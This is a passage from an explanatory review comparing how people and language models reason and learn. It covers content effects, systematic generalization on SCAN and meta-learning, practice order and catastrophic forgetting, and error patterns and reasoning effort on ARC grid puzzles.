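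The team repeated the analysis with 96 problems in which only one object changed. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people said the coffee would get colder. When the coffee was replaced with stew, fewer than 1% said the stew would get colder. Gemma 4 12B was even more sensitive to such changes, and its preferences correlated with people's accuracy at 0.40. Content-sensitive heads again mattered most for this agreement.

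These results are good evidence that models contain both kinds of head and that content-sensitive heads contribute more to their human-like answers. But the size of that contribution is less certain. Content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, and later layers depend on their output, so switching them off may do more general damage. Across the 15 models, switching them off also reduced accuracy more than switching off the other kinds of head. Some of the lost agreement with people may therefore have come from the models getting worse at the task overall. Comparing content-sensitive heads with random heads from the same layers would help to rule this out.

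The evidence about brains is indirect, because nobody switched off any part of a person's brain. If the content-sensitive parts of a model predict people's mistakes, people's answers also depend on content, but their brains could produce that dependence in another way. The shared-data explanation is also possible. The models learned from text that people wrote, so a head that links stew with stoves may predict people's answers because people often write about stew on stoves.

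### Pattern matching or limited models of the world?

Studdiford and Lupyan argue that people and language models both reason mainly by pattern matching, in which the whole situation, including its details, brings to mind a familiar response. The rival account is that people reason with world models, which are internal representations of how things are arranged and affect each other. A good world model would treat north the same way for a city and a painting. On this account, people make mistakes because they have too little time or memory to use their world models fully.

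Mental models theory is a detailed version of the rival account. Suppose some artists are bakers and some bakers are chemists. A person might picture someone who is all three and, by stopping there, wrongly conclude that some artists are chemists. A more careful person would look for a counterexample and realise that the bakers who are artists might not be the bakers who are chemists.

Eisape and colleagues compared PaLM 2 with hundreds of versions of a program that reasons in this way. Larger models behaved more like versions that search harder for counterexamples, even when only errors were analyzed. An abstract but limited procedure can therefore also describe how language models behave, at least when prior beliefs don't bear on the problem. Content can't explain every shared mistake, since people and models also settle on some of the same wrong rules in abstract grid puzzles.

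The coffee and stew problems are harder to explain with this account. They have the same number of words and steps, so they should need about the same time and memory, yet people's accuracy differed by almost 80 percentage points. A defender of the account could reply that people picture different scenes, with the coffee already in a cup and the stew in a pot that hasn't been heated yet. They might then reason correctly about a situation that the question didn't describe.

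Models make fewer mistakes when they write out their steps, which seems to favour the rival account. Studdiford and Lupyan reply that these models may have learned patterns better suited to the task, perhaps through post-training, without using more abstract representations. They can't check this in GPT-5.2 because its internal workings are not public. They also accept that people can step back and notice their mistakes, so their argument is about how people usually reason, not how they are able to reason.

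A better test would give randomly chosen people more time and ask them to draw each scene before answering. If their drawings showed the stew on the table and they still said it would get warmer, pattern matching would be the better explanation. If they drew it on the stove, they would have misunderstood the question.

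## Combining known parts in new ways, and the effect of practice order

People are often good at systematic generalization, the ability to use known parts correctly in new combinations. Someone who learns that "to dax" means to hop on one leg can immediately follow the instruction "dax twice" or "sing and dax". This is surprising if people and language models rely on familiar patterns as much as Studdiford and Lupyan argue, because unfamiliar combinations should then be hard for both.

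Neural networks were bad at combining known parts in new ways for decades, and some researchers concluded that the mind can't work like a network. Networks can now do it after the right kind of practice. The order and variety of that practice also affect networks in some of the same ways they affect people, although networks forget what they learned earlier much more easily.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

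Anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that a theory of the mind has to explain this. They explained it by proposing that thoughts have parts and a structure, much as sentences do. A mind that builds "John loves Mary" from separate symbols for John, Mary and loving can use the same symbols to build "Mary loves John". They called such a system of mental symbols a language of thought.

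They were arguing against connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks. A network could represent "John loves Mary" with one pattern of activity and "Mary loves John" with an unrelated one, so training could teach it one thought without the other. An engineer could also build a network that had both thoughts, but nothing about networks in general guarantees it. People who can think one of these thoughts always seem able to think the other.

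*Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma for connectionists. If connectionism can't explain why the two abilities occur together, it is not an adequate theory of the mind. If it explains this by having networks implement a language of thought, it is not an alternative to Fodor and Pylyshyn's theory.

Chater and Oaksford replied in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990) that connectionists had often built networks with structured representations, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several such networks that researchers had put forward as answers to the dilemma, but finds it generally unclear whether any of them escaped it.

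Other critics questioned how systematic people are, as Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) recount in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* The content effects in syllogisms are an example of unsystematic reasoning. They weaken the argument but don't defeat it, because people who misjudge a syllogism still understand its sentences, and would understand them with the nouns swapped.

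Experiments can show whether a network that has learned the parts usually learns to combine them, but not what is guaranteed for networks in general.

### The SCAN test

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested the ability to combine known parts in new ways using SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands made from 13 words. Each command, such as "jump opposite left after walk around left", has exactly one correct sequence of actions.

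"After" means that the second half comes first. To "walk around left", the network has to turn left and walk, four times over, which completes a circle. To "jump opposite left", it has to turn left twice, so that it faces backwards, and then jump. The correct answer therefore has 11 actions:

turn left, walk, turn left, walk, turn left, walk, turn left, walk, turn left, turn left, jump

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and were then the leading design for translation. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 0.2% of the rest wrong. Another network got about 93% right after training on just 4% of the commands. But these tests were easy, because the networks had seen almost every part of a test command in other combinations.

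The networks did much worse when the test commands differed systematically from the training commands. In one experiment, they trained on commands that needed up to 22 actions and were tested on commands that needed 24 to 48. The best network failed on 79.2% of these. It still failed on 39.8% when the researchers gave it the correct answer length, so stopping too early was only part of the problem.

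In another experiment, the training data included "jump" only on its own, but "walk", "run" and "look" in all kinds of commands. The networks were then tested on commands such as "jump twice". The best network got 98.8% of them wrong.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization. Follow-up studies, which *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) summarises, mostly confirmed the original finding. One of them taught networks "jump", "around" and "right" in several combinations and then tested "jump around right". The study found more evidence of systematic generalization but still concluded that the networks had not learned the rules. Convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones, but their errors were not systematic, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any single rule.

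### Practising on many small languages

Lake and Baroni had assumed that people would find such commands easy. In 2023 they tested people and a network on the same task. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, taught 25 people an invented language whose sentences stood for rows of coloured circles. Some words named a colour:

- "dax" means red, "wif" means green and "lug" means blue.

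Others did something to the words around them:

- "fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red.
- "blicket" alternates two colours, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green.
- "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red.

People had to work out these meanings from 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and then translate 10 new instructions. One was "wif blicket dax kiki lug". Here "wif blicket dax" gives green, red, green, and "kiki" puts the blue circle from "lug" in front, so the answer is blue, green, red, green.

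People gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any in the examples. Their errors followed patterns. In about a quarter of them, people gave one circle for each word, as if "fep" were a colour too. When people made mistakes with "kiki", they often kept the circles in the same order as the words.

These errors seem to reflect preferences people already had. Another 29 people guessed the meanings of invented instructions without seeing any examples. Of these, 62% used one circle per word, 79% kept the order of the words, and 93% gave every instruction a different answer. Such preferences, called inductive biases, often help because many words in real languages work this way.

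The network was a small transformer with about 1.4 million parameters. Most large language models are also transformers. When Lake and Baroni trained a transformer in the ordinary way on the 14 examples, it got none of the new instructions right.

They then tried meta-learning, in which a network practises on many related tasks to get better at learning new ones. Each of the 100,000 practice tasks had its own randomly generated grammar, with new meanings for the words. In each task, the network received a few examples and some new instructions, and training adjusted its connections to improve its answers to the instructions. Memorising what "dax" meant did not help, because the word would mean something else in the next task. The network could improve only by getting better at working out meanings from examples and combining them.

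For the final test, Lake and Baroni froze the network's connections and gave it the language people had learned. The table compares people's answers with answers drawn at random from the network's probabilities.

| | People | Network after meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers when the output was longer than in any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that gave one circle per word | 24.4% | 56.3% |
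| Errors with "kiki" that kept the order of the words | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The same instructions also tended to be hard for both people and the network, with a correlation of 0.79 across only ten instructions. When the network gave its most probable answer instead of a random one, its most systematic version got everything right.

The network's errors match people's mostly because Lake and Baroni put human-like errors into its training. For 20% of the practice instructions, they replaced the correct answer with one that used one circle per word or that might apply a function to its inputs in the wrong order. When they trained the same network only on correct answers, it predicted people's responses much worse. A hand-written program that was given the rules and made the same two kinds of error predicted the responses about as well as the original network did. The match is also imperfect, since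 the network made the one-circle-per-word error more often than people did.

The network's success at combining words is better evidence, because it did not come from people's scores. The same approach also nearly solved the "jump" test in SCAN. Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of words such as "jump" and "walk" in each practice task, and the failure rate was 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same architecture with ordinary training. But the network still failed every command in the test of longer action sequences. Lake and Baroni concluded that meta-learning works when a new task resembles the practice tasks, but doesn't help with kinds of generalization the network has never practised.

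These results support Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that a network's architecture doesn't guarantee the ability to combine known parts in new ways, since the same architecture could fail or succeed almost completely depending on its training. But they undermine the conclusion that networks can't be good models of how people combine ideas, because people may also need practice. Children are not born with an adult's ability to combine instructions, and they get better at learning words as they grow. How people acquire the ability remains open, because children don't practise on 100,000 artificial grammars.

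Large language models get no such special training, and in 2023 Lake and Baroni's preliminary tests suggested that even GPT-4 might do poorly on this kind of task. In 2025, Griffiths and colleagues judged that a gap between people and networks remained but was smaller than ever. They note that models can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, a combination that training text is unlikely to contain. Even GPT-2, a much older model, produced sentences with a grammatical structure absent from its training text about 67% of the time.

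One possible reason is that predicting varied text works as a kind of meta-learning, since each new document may use words or follow rules in its own way. But the text also includes computer code and mathematics, which people designed to be systematic. Griffiths and colleagues accept that networks seem to behave systematically only after training on material that symbolic systems produced, and that networks trained on as much language as a child hears don't yet show strong abilities of this kind. When a finished language model combines ideas well, it's hard to tell whether the ability comes from learning as people do or from training on data that people produced.

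### Practice in blocks and mixed practice

Meta-learning gives a network two ways to learn. In-weight learning changes its connection strengths a little after each error, while in-context learning uses examples in the current input and leaves the connections unchanged. In *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) compare in-context learning to working memory and in-weight learning to the slow build-up of long-term memories and habits. Pavlick uses board games as an example in Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning*. A first game takes a while to understand, but someone who has learned a hundred can pick up the next one quickly.

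Russin and colleagues used this distinction to explain why people learn better from blocked practice in some experiments and from interleaved practice in others. A student learning two kinds of thing, A and B, can practise all the A's and then all the B's (blocked) or shuffle them together (interleaved).

In one human study, the better practice order depended on the sorting rule. Participants sorted items that varied in two features, as lines can vary in length and angle. When only one feature mattered, as when short lines are A's and long lines are B's, they learned better from blocked practice, by 0.47 standard deviations. When the category depended on both features together, a rule that is hard to put into words, they learned better from interleaved practice, by 0.33 standard deviations.

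Russin and colleagues built a similar task for transformers. Each feature had 8 possible values, which gave 64 items, and the networks were shown 32 of them. They first trained networks from scratch, so only in-weight learning was possible. These networks always did better with interleaved practice, whichever rule applied. With blocked practice, they learned the A's and then forgot them while learning the B's, because the new changes to the connections overwrote the old ones. This is called catastrophic forgetting.

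They then gave other networks 12,000 practice tasks, all with a simple rule and blocked examples. These networks could then learn a new simple rule in context, with their connections frozen, and did so better when the examples came in blocks. The networks struggled when the category depended on both features. Finally, the researchers let a network learn both in context and by changing its connections. It learned better from blocked examples when the rule was simple, and from interleaved examples when it wasn't.

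The second task tested whether learners could combine what they knew. In the original human study, people learned where each of 25 coloured animals belonged on a grid. The colour might set the horizontal position and the animal the vertical one. If blue means column 3 and alligator means row 2, the blue alligator belongs at (3, 2).

People studied only nine of the animals. Five shared a colour and five were the same kind of animal, with one in both groups. These nine include every colour and every kind of animal, so they are enough to work out the other 16. After blocked practice, 47 of 58 people (81%) could place the new combinations, compared with 36 of 60 (60%) after interleaved practice. Blocking may make the rule easier to notice because one coordinate stays the same while the other changes.

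Networks with only in-weight learning memorised the nine examples but could not place the other animals. Networks that had practised on 12,000 versions of the task placed almost all of them, and did better with blocked examples. When Russin and colleagues rotated the grid by 45 degrees, so that the colour and the animal each affected both coordinates, in-context learning failed and interleaved practice worked better than blocked practice. If people work the same way, they should also do better with interleaved practice on the rotated grid, but the human study did not test this.

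Russin and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 the task as text, with no extra training. Both models could place new combinations when given nine examples. They did better when the examples came in blocks, and did poorly on the rotated grid.

People and networks may do better with blocked examples for different reasons. The small networks acquired this advantage from their practice tasks, which were all blocked, and further tests by Russin and colleagues confirmed that the practice tasks determined whether it appeared. In people, limited working memory could produce it. The explanation for interleaving is closer to a shared learning process, because forgetting comes from how the connections change.

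The advantage of blocked practice is harder to explain in language models. Russin and colleagues speculate that it arises because writers tend to put related examples next to each other. That would be a shared-data explanation, although human memory may be part of the reason people write that way.

### The trade-off between flexibility and retention

In-context learning is fast but temporary. A network that has learned a rule from examples in its input can't use those examples once they are gone, unless its connections have also changed. The better it performs in context, the less its connections change, because those changes depend on errors.

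The standard training method makes this precise. If the network gives the correct answer a probability of p, the push to raise that answer's score is proportional to:

1 − p

The push is 0.5 when p is 0.5, but only 0.01 when the network has already worked out the rule and p is 0.99, so the network then learns about fifty times less from the answer.

Russin and colleagues tested the consequences by randomly blocking the network's attention to some of the examples, which is roughly equivalent to giving a person more to keep in mind. The more examples they blocked, the more slowly the network learned and the worse it did on new combinations. But it also made more errors during training, so its connections changed more. When the researchers later removed all the examples from the input, the network retained more of what it had been trained on.

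People show a similar trade-off. In earlier experiments that Russin and colleagues describe, people learned which response went with each stimulus, such as a picture. They learned small sets within a few tries. Larger sets took longer to learn, but people remembered them better afterwards. Brain recordings also showed weaker error signals when people could rely on working memory, and weaker signals predicted worse retention.

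This overlap fits the shared-learning explanation well, because nobody trained the networks to remember more after difficult practice, and no text about human memory could have taught them to. But the overlap could arise in any system with a fast temporary memory and a slow permanent one that learns from errors, so it doesn't show that brains change their connections by the same method as networks.

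### When learners memorise and when they find the rule

In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, a University of Oxford study, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) varied how often the same examples came up. Including a replication, 530 people took part. On each trial they saw a picture in the middle of a ring of seven pictures and seven numbers, chose a number, and then found out whether they were right. Nobody told them the rule, which was to find the same picture in the ring and move three steps clockwise to a number.

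They could also succeed without the rule by remembering which number went with each picture. How useful this was depended on how often pictures recurred. The researchers set the frequency of the k-th most common picture with this formula:

frequency of picture k ∝ 1 / k^α

When α was 0, all pictures were equally common, and people saw a different one in each of the 150 trials. When α was 4, one picture appeared in 139 trials, another in 9 and a third in 2.

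After training, the researchers gave people two kinds of test without feedback. One used new pictures, so only the rule could help, while the other used a familiar picture that did not appear in the ring, so only memory could help. Guessing would be correct about 10% of the time on either test. The researchers also gave small transformers an equivalent task, with lists of random numbers in place of pictures.

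| Training | Learner | New pictures (rule needed) | Familiar pictures (memory needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures equally common (α = 0) | People | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| All pictures equally common (α = 0) | Transformers | Nearly 100% | About 10% |
| A few pictures very common (α = 4) | People | 17.0% | 97.4% |
| A few pictures very common (α = 4) | Transformers | About 10% | Nearly 100% |

People and transformers both switched from the rule to memory at an α of around 1. Only 4% of people did well on both the rule test and the memory test, and the 6.7% of transformers that beat chance on both did so only weakly.

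The researchers also looked at how each learner applied the rule. In the transformer, one attention head linked every picture in the ring to the number three steps ahead. Another then found the number linked to the picture in question. For people, they blurred the screen and let 40 participants uncover small parts of it with a mouse. Those who trained on varied pictures usually uncovered the matching picture (84.5% of trials) and the correct number (82.8%). Those who trained on repeated pictures did so much less often (43.0% and 32.6%).

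The two methods have the same parts in a different order. People first searched for the picture and then counted three steps, while the transformer linked all the pictures and numbers before searching. The similarity is also weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because any person or model that follows the rule has to find both the picture and the number.

### What artificial material can and cannot separate

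Unlike a finished language model, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's transformers could not have copied people, because they started with random connections and saw no text or human answers. Arithmetic-GPT had a similar advantage, but its more realistic training numbers came from how people talk and spend. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield chose the frequencies themselves and changed them for both people and transformers, so they could see whether both responded in the same way.

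This makes a shared-data explanation very unlikely, but it leaves the shared-task explanation open. People have nothing useful to memorise if every picture is new, but if one picture fills 139 of 150 trials, a learner can do very well without looking for a rule. Any learner that settles on the first method that works might then behave this way.

Results from other kinds of network provide some evidence against that. The researchers gave the same material to feed-forward networks, which have no attention, and to LSTMs, which are recurrent networks. Both learned the training trials but showed no effective in-context learning, so the task alone doesn't produce the human pattern in every learner that can master the training. The pattern depended on the architecture, as the shared-learning explanation predicts, and transformers may share something with people that these networks lack. However,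 other studies have found that such networks can learn in context under some conditions, and Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield warn against concluding that people and transformers use the same algorithm.

Artificial material also controls only what people learn during the experiment. Adults arrive with years of practice at finding rules, while the transformers had to learn everything from the task. That may help explain why people needed only 150 trials, whereas the transformers trained on 640,000 (5,000 batches of 128).

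Meta-learning can give a network something like a person's earlier experience, but researchers have to invent that experience. Lake and Baroni included human-like errors in it, and Russin and colleagues used only blocked tasks. Their comparisons are most informative where they changed the earlier experience and checked which human-like effects disappeared.

### Keeping earlier learning

People and networks differed most clearly when Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield changed the order of the material. Half the trials had varied pictures and half had repeated ones. When they shuffled the two kinds together, 17 of 50 people (34%) and 31 of 50 transformers (62%) learned both the rule and the individual pictures.

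In the next experiment, one group of 50 people saw the varied pictures first and the repeated ones afterwards, while another 50 saw them in the opposite order. People who started with varied pictures were better at applying the rule to new pictures and just as good at remembering familiar ones. They could learn the rule and then memorize particular pictures. People who started with repeated pictures had trouble discovering the rule later, perhaps because memorizing was already working for them.

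The researchers predicted this result before collecting the data, but the evidence for it is moderate. There is weaker evidence that starting with varied pictures helps the same person learn both abilities. On a combined measure of the two, the difference was statistically significant (P = 0.036), but in a Bayesian analysis the data were about equally likely with and without a difference.

Transformers didn't benefit from either order. Those that started with varied pictures learned the rule but lost it while memorising the repeated ones, and those that started with repeated pictures forgot them while learning the rule. At the end, almost none could both apply the rule and remember the repeated pictures.

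Russin and colleagues saw the same weakness in their networks, whose accuracy on the A's fell sharply while they trained on the B's. People may forget this way too, which could be why they sometimes learn better from interleaved practice, but their forgetting is modest. One likely reason is that the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, stores different experiences in patterns that overlap very little, so new learning disturbs old memories less than it does in a network that uses the same connections for everything.

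This may also be why teaching in a sensible order, which people take for granted, has done little for language models. In the first BabyLM challenge, a competition to train models on fewer than 100 million words, many teams deliberately ordered the training text, but none had much success with it. People seem to have an advantage only when material comes in stages. When the researchers shuffled the trials, nearly twice as many transformers as people learned both skills.

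## Abstract grid puzzles: shared wrong rules and shared effort

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's participants had 150 trials to discover a single rule. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, every puzzle has its own rule and usually only two to five examples. Each example is a pair of coloured grids, an input and an output. The solver has to work out how the inputs become the outputs, then build the output for a new input, cell by cell.

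Matching wrong answers are especially informative on ARC because so many wrong answers are possible. With ten colours, even a three-by-three grid can be filled in a billion ways.

### A puzzle with a tempting wrong rule

In one ARC puzzle, each grid contains several shapes, and the rule is to colour the odd one out red and the others blue. This is a simplified version, with letters for the shapes:

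| Grid | Shapes, left to right | Red if the rule is "odd one out" | Red if the rule is "rightmost" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | A A B | B | B |
| Example 2 | C C C D | D | D |
| Example 3 | E F F | E | The last F |
| Test | G H H H | G | The last H |

Someone who looks only at the first two examples could easily decide that the rightmost shape turns red. The third example rules this out, but "rightmost" still explains the most common wrong answer people gave to the real puzzle.

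### Finding the rule behind a wrong answer

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues looked for such rules in hundreds of puzzles. The human answers came from *H-ARC* (2024), a dataset of more than 1,700 people's attempts at the 800 public ARC puzzles. People had up to three attempts at each puzzle and learned after each attempt whether it was right.

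The team first removed errors that probably didn't come from a wrong rule, such as blank grids, copies of the input and larger grids with only one or two wrong cells. This left 7,402 wrong attempts by 1,387 people. For each different wrong answer, they then followed these steps:

1. They took a program that solves the puzzle correctly, written as a list of simple operations such as "rotate" or "recolour". A person had written the programs for the 400 training puzzles, and Google's Gemini wrote most of those for the 400 evaluation puzzles.
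2. They showed Gemini the correct program and the wrong answer, and asked it to change a few lines (at most eight) so that the program would produce that answer. They collected 15 proposals.
3. They deleted any lines that no longer affected the result, ran each program and kept it only if it reproduced the wrong answer, again allowing for one or two stray cells in larger grids.

In the puzzle about shapes, replacing "least common" with "rightmost" is enough.

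These programs reproduced 49.1% of the wrong attempts, and the closest program for each error differed from the correct one by about three edits on average. Trying all of the more than 16 million possible single-line changes reproduced only 25.8% of the errors on the training puzzles. Many errors therefore needed more than one change.

Running the programs catches explanations from Gemini that sound plausible but don't produce the right grid. But different programs can produce the same grid, so a match doesn't prove that the person used that rule.

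### What people's wrong rules look like

The programs for people's errors tended to be simple. On the training puzzles, they were 19.1% shorter than the correct programs. Some shortening was inevitable because the procedure could delete lines but not add them, so LeGris and colleagues also ran it on correct answers. Those programs were only 5.2% shorter. On the evaluation puzzles, the programs were 24.3% shorter for errors and 2.7% shorter for correct answers.

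In one puzzle, the solver must try eight rotations and reflections of a pattern and pick the one that fits some scattered coloured cells. Many people seem to have used a single fixed flip or rotation instead, which makes 14 lines of the correct program unnecessary.

The control may not remove all of the procedure's bias. Changes that alter the answer probably make other lines useless more often than changes that preserve it, even if nobody prefers simple rules. Comparing people's errors with randomly generated wrong answers would help to check for this bias. The method also tends to miss rules that are more complicated than the correct one, and such rules may have produced some of the half of errors it couldn't reproduce.

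LeGris and colleagues also ran each program on the examples that people had seen. Of the errors the researchers could reproduce, 20.9% came from rules, like "rightmost", that fit only some of the examples. Another 1.7% came from rules that fit every example, which were arguably as valid as the intended rule. The remaining 77.4% came from rules that fit none.

When a rule fit only some of the examples, those examples were the first ones in 35.8% of cases and the last ones in 16.4%. This may be because people settle on a rule early and stop checking, or because puzzle designers put the simplest examples first. Showing the examples in a random order would distinguish between these explanations.

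LeGris and colleagues interpret the results as satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for accepting a solution that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. The partial fits are good evidence for this, but they make up only about a tenth of the wrong attempts. It's less clear why someone would be satisfied with a rule that fits no example. Perhaps some people had a better rule in mind and applied it badly.

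The most common type of error was using the wrong feature, such as a shape's position instead of its rarity. This accounted for 45.2% of the errors reproduced on the training puzzles. A language model sorted the errors into types, and it was correct about three-quarters of the time in a test of the whole procedure.

### The errors of reasoning models

The team then gave the 400 training puzzles to two open reasoning models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They ran GPT-OSS at low, medium and high reasoning effort. In this table, "extra shortening" is how much shorter the error programs were than the control programs, in percentage points.

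| Solver | Puzzles solved | Errors reproduced | Extra shortening | Rules that fit some examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, one attempt | 59.9% | 52.4% | 13.9 | 22.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 14.7 | 33.6% |
| GPT-OSS, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% | 15.3 | 33.0% |
| GPT-OSS, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% | 21.1 | 19.6% |
| GPT-OSS, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% | 24.5 | 14.7% |

At lower effort settings, GPT-OSS made errors that simpler programs could reproduce, and its wrong rules explained fewer of the examples. The network and its training were the same at every setting, so differences in training text can't explain this change. The change fits the shared-task explanation better. There are many more complicated rules than simple ones, so any solver that starts with simple rules and stops early will often end up with one that is too simple.

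The models' bias toward rules that fit the first examples was weaker and less consistent than people's. Qwen's partial rules fit the first examples about as often as the last ones (28.7% and 27.9%). GPT-OSS showed the bias across all its errors, but on the 56 puzzles where people and every version of the models made at least one error, it did so only at high effort.

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) describes many human errors as near misses, in which the person had clearly understood the idea. It found the errors of GPT-4, an older model, harder to interpret. The reasoning models' errors seem more systematic than GPT-4's, although the two studies used different methods.

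### Telling human errors from machine errors

If people and models made the same kinds of mistakes, nobody could tell which of them had made a given error. LeGris and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to predict whether an error came from a person or a model. The classifiers were given only the operations that the error program had gained or lost compared with the correct program.

Each classifier's score is the probability that it rates the model's error as more likely to be a model's when given one human error and one model error on the same puzzle. The three classifiers scored between 0.65 and 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination, so the errors were similar but not the same. Models added arithmetic, such as doubling a number, in 10–16% of their errors, compared with about 5% of people's. People more often left out a single drawing or colouring step.

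The classifiers recognised errors from GPT-OSS at low effort most easily, with scores of 0.74 to 0.77. For Qwen and for GPT-OSS at high effort, the scores were between 0.57 and 0.63, which was not reliably better than guessing. Stronger models may make more human-like errors, or the classifiers may have had too little data, since they were trained on 991 errors from the low-effort version but only 197 from Qwen. They were also given a very rough description of each error, and a more detailed one might have revealed other differences.

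People and models failed on largely different puzzles, which is the clearest limit to the overlap. People's success rates correlated with each model's at only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between the models. The same was true of the document searches and image tests. On the grid puzzles, this may be because people saw coloured shapes while the models read rows of numbers, so a pattern obvious to the eye might have been hard to find in the text.

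Gemini also proposed the programs for both groups. If it tends to suggest certain kinds of changes, human and model errors would look more alike than they are.

### Do people and models spend effort on the same problems?

A solver's effort can be informative even when its answer is correct. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2025) compared how long people took on seven types of problem with how many tokens reasoning models wrote before answering. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and ARC took the most.

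Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that the time people spent on problems correlated with the number of tokens DeepSeek-R1 used. The correlation averaged 0.57 within a type of problem and was 0.97 across the seven types. The 0.97 is based on only seven averages, and some of these problems are obviously longer than others. The 0.57 is more informative because it compares similar problems. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, found a similar match when people and models had to infer the best explanation for something, a task where the form of a problem gives little clue to its difficulty.

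Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, doubt that the match reflects similar thinking. One of them, Bowers, had criticised Centaur on similar grounds. When they changed how much GPT-OSS-120B wrote on six of the tasks, its accuracy hardly changed on five. They suggest that models write more on hard problems because their training data pairs hard problems with long solutions, which would be a shared-data explanation of the match.

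Hu and Wang found some evidence against it. In their tests of two GPT-OSS models, harder sums led to longer reasoning in 47 of 48 comparisons. They also describe an earlier experiment with smaller models trained to imitate a reasoning model's written steps. The average correlation with human times was 0.64 for the original models but 0.34 for the imitators. Copying long solutions was not enough to reproduce the original models' match with human times, and rewards for correct answers may have contributed to that match. This favours the shared-task explanation, because a solver that has to get the right answer must do more work on problems that require more steps.

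GPT-OSS solved nearly three times as many ARC puzzles at high reasoning effort as at low effort. But the match between reasoning length and human times was much weaker. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the data and found correlations of only 0.16 to 0.30 on individual ARC puzzles.

Wang also compared successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. People spent about 27% longer on successful attempts, while models wrote more on failed ones, probably because some people gave up. Among people's failures, the fastest quarter involved a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. Models kept going, and their failed attempts contained more phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" than successful attempts of the same length. However, each model tried each puzzle only once, so these comparisons are between different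 models. A model that has more trouble with a puzzle than the others might both write more and fail.

People and models may therefore find some of the same problems hard but respond differently to the difficulty. People get tired or bored and have other things to do, but a model has no such reason to stop unless its training or settings provide one.

### When thinking makes things worse

More thought can also reduce accuracy. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose six tasks on which psychologists had found that people do worse when they deliberate or put their thoughts into words. They predicted that writing out steps would reduce models' accuracy only where models had the same limitation as people. The table gives GPT-4o's results.

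| Task | Why thinking may hurt people | GPT-4o answering directly | GPT-4o writing out steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether letter strings follow a hidden pattern | The pattern is hard to put into words | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Recognising a face | Words describe faces poorly | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Learning labels that have exceptions | People look for a general rule | 2.9 passes through the list | 12.5 passes through the list |
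| Noticing a contradiction | Trying to explain it makes it seem consistent | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Judging when water in a tilted glass reaches the rim | Imagining the movement works better than words | 38% | 40% |
| Choosing the best apartment | There is too much to remember | 80% | 87% |

The first three tasks supported the prediction, and most of the other models tested also did worse on them. The task with exceptions resembles an ARC puzzle with a tempting wrong rule. The model had to sort ten vehicles into two groups, and one feature gave the right group 80% of the time. Each vehicle also had its own colour, so remembering each colour's group always worked. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, it got stuck at about eight out of ten, probably because it kept looking for a general rule.

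The apartment task shows a difference in memory, because people saw each fact for one second but the models could reread all of them. The results for contradictions were mixed, since Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model at answering directly, fell from 73.2% to 68.2% when it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues note that adapting the tasks for models might have removed the conditions that make thinking harmful.

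These models were from 2024, but newer ones can also do worse with more reasoning. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking helped with questions about social intentions but hurt on some questions about simple physics, where the model's first answer was sometimes right. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning was associated with failure on theory-of-mind tasks, and that limiting its length helped. The benefit from limiting length is more convincing evidence than the association, because hard questions could cause both long reasoning and wrong answers.

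### Do errors stay human-like as scores rise?

LeGris and colleagues note that the best models now solve nearly all of the original ARC puzzles (ARC-AGI-1). ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind. On these, OpenAI's o3 scored 3%, as Chollet and colleagues (2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2*. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

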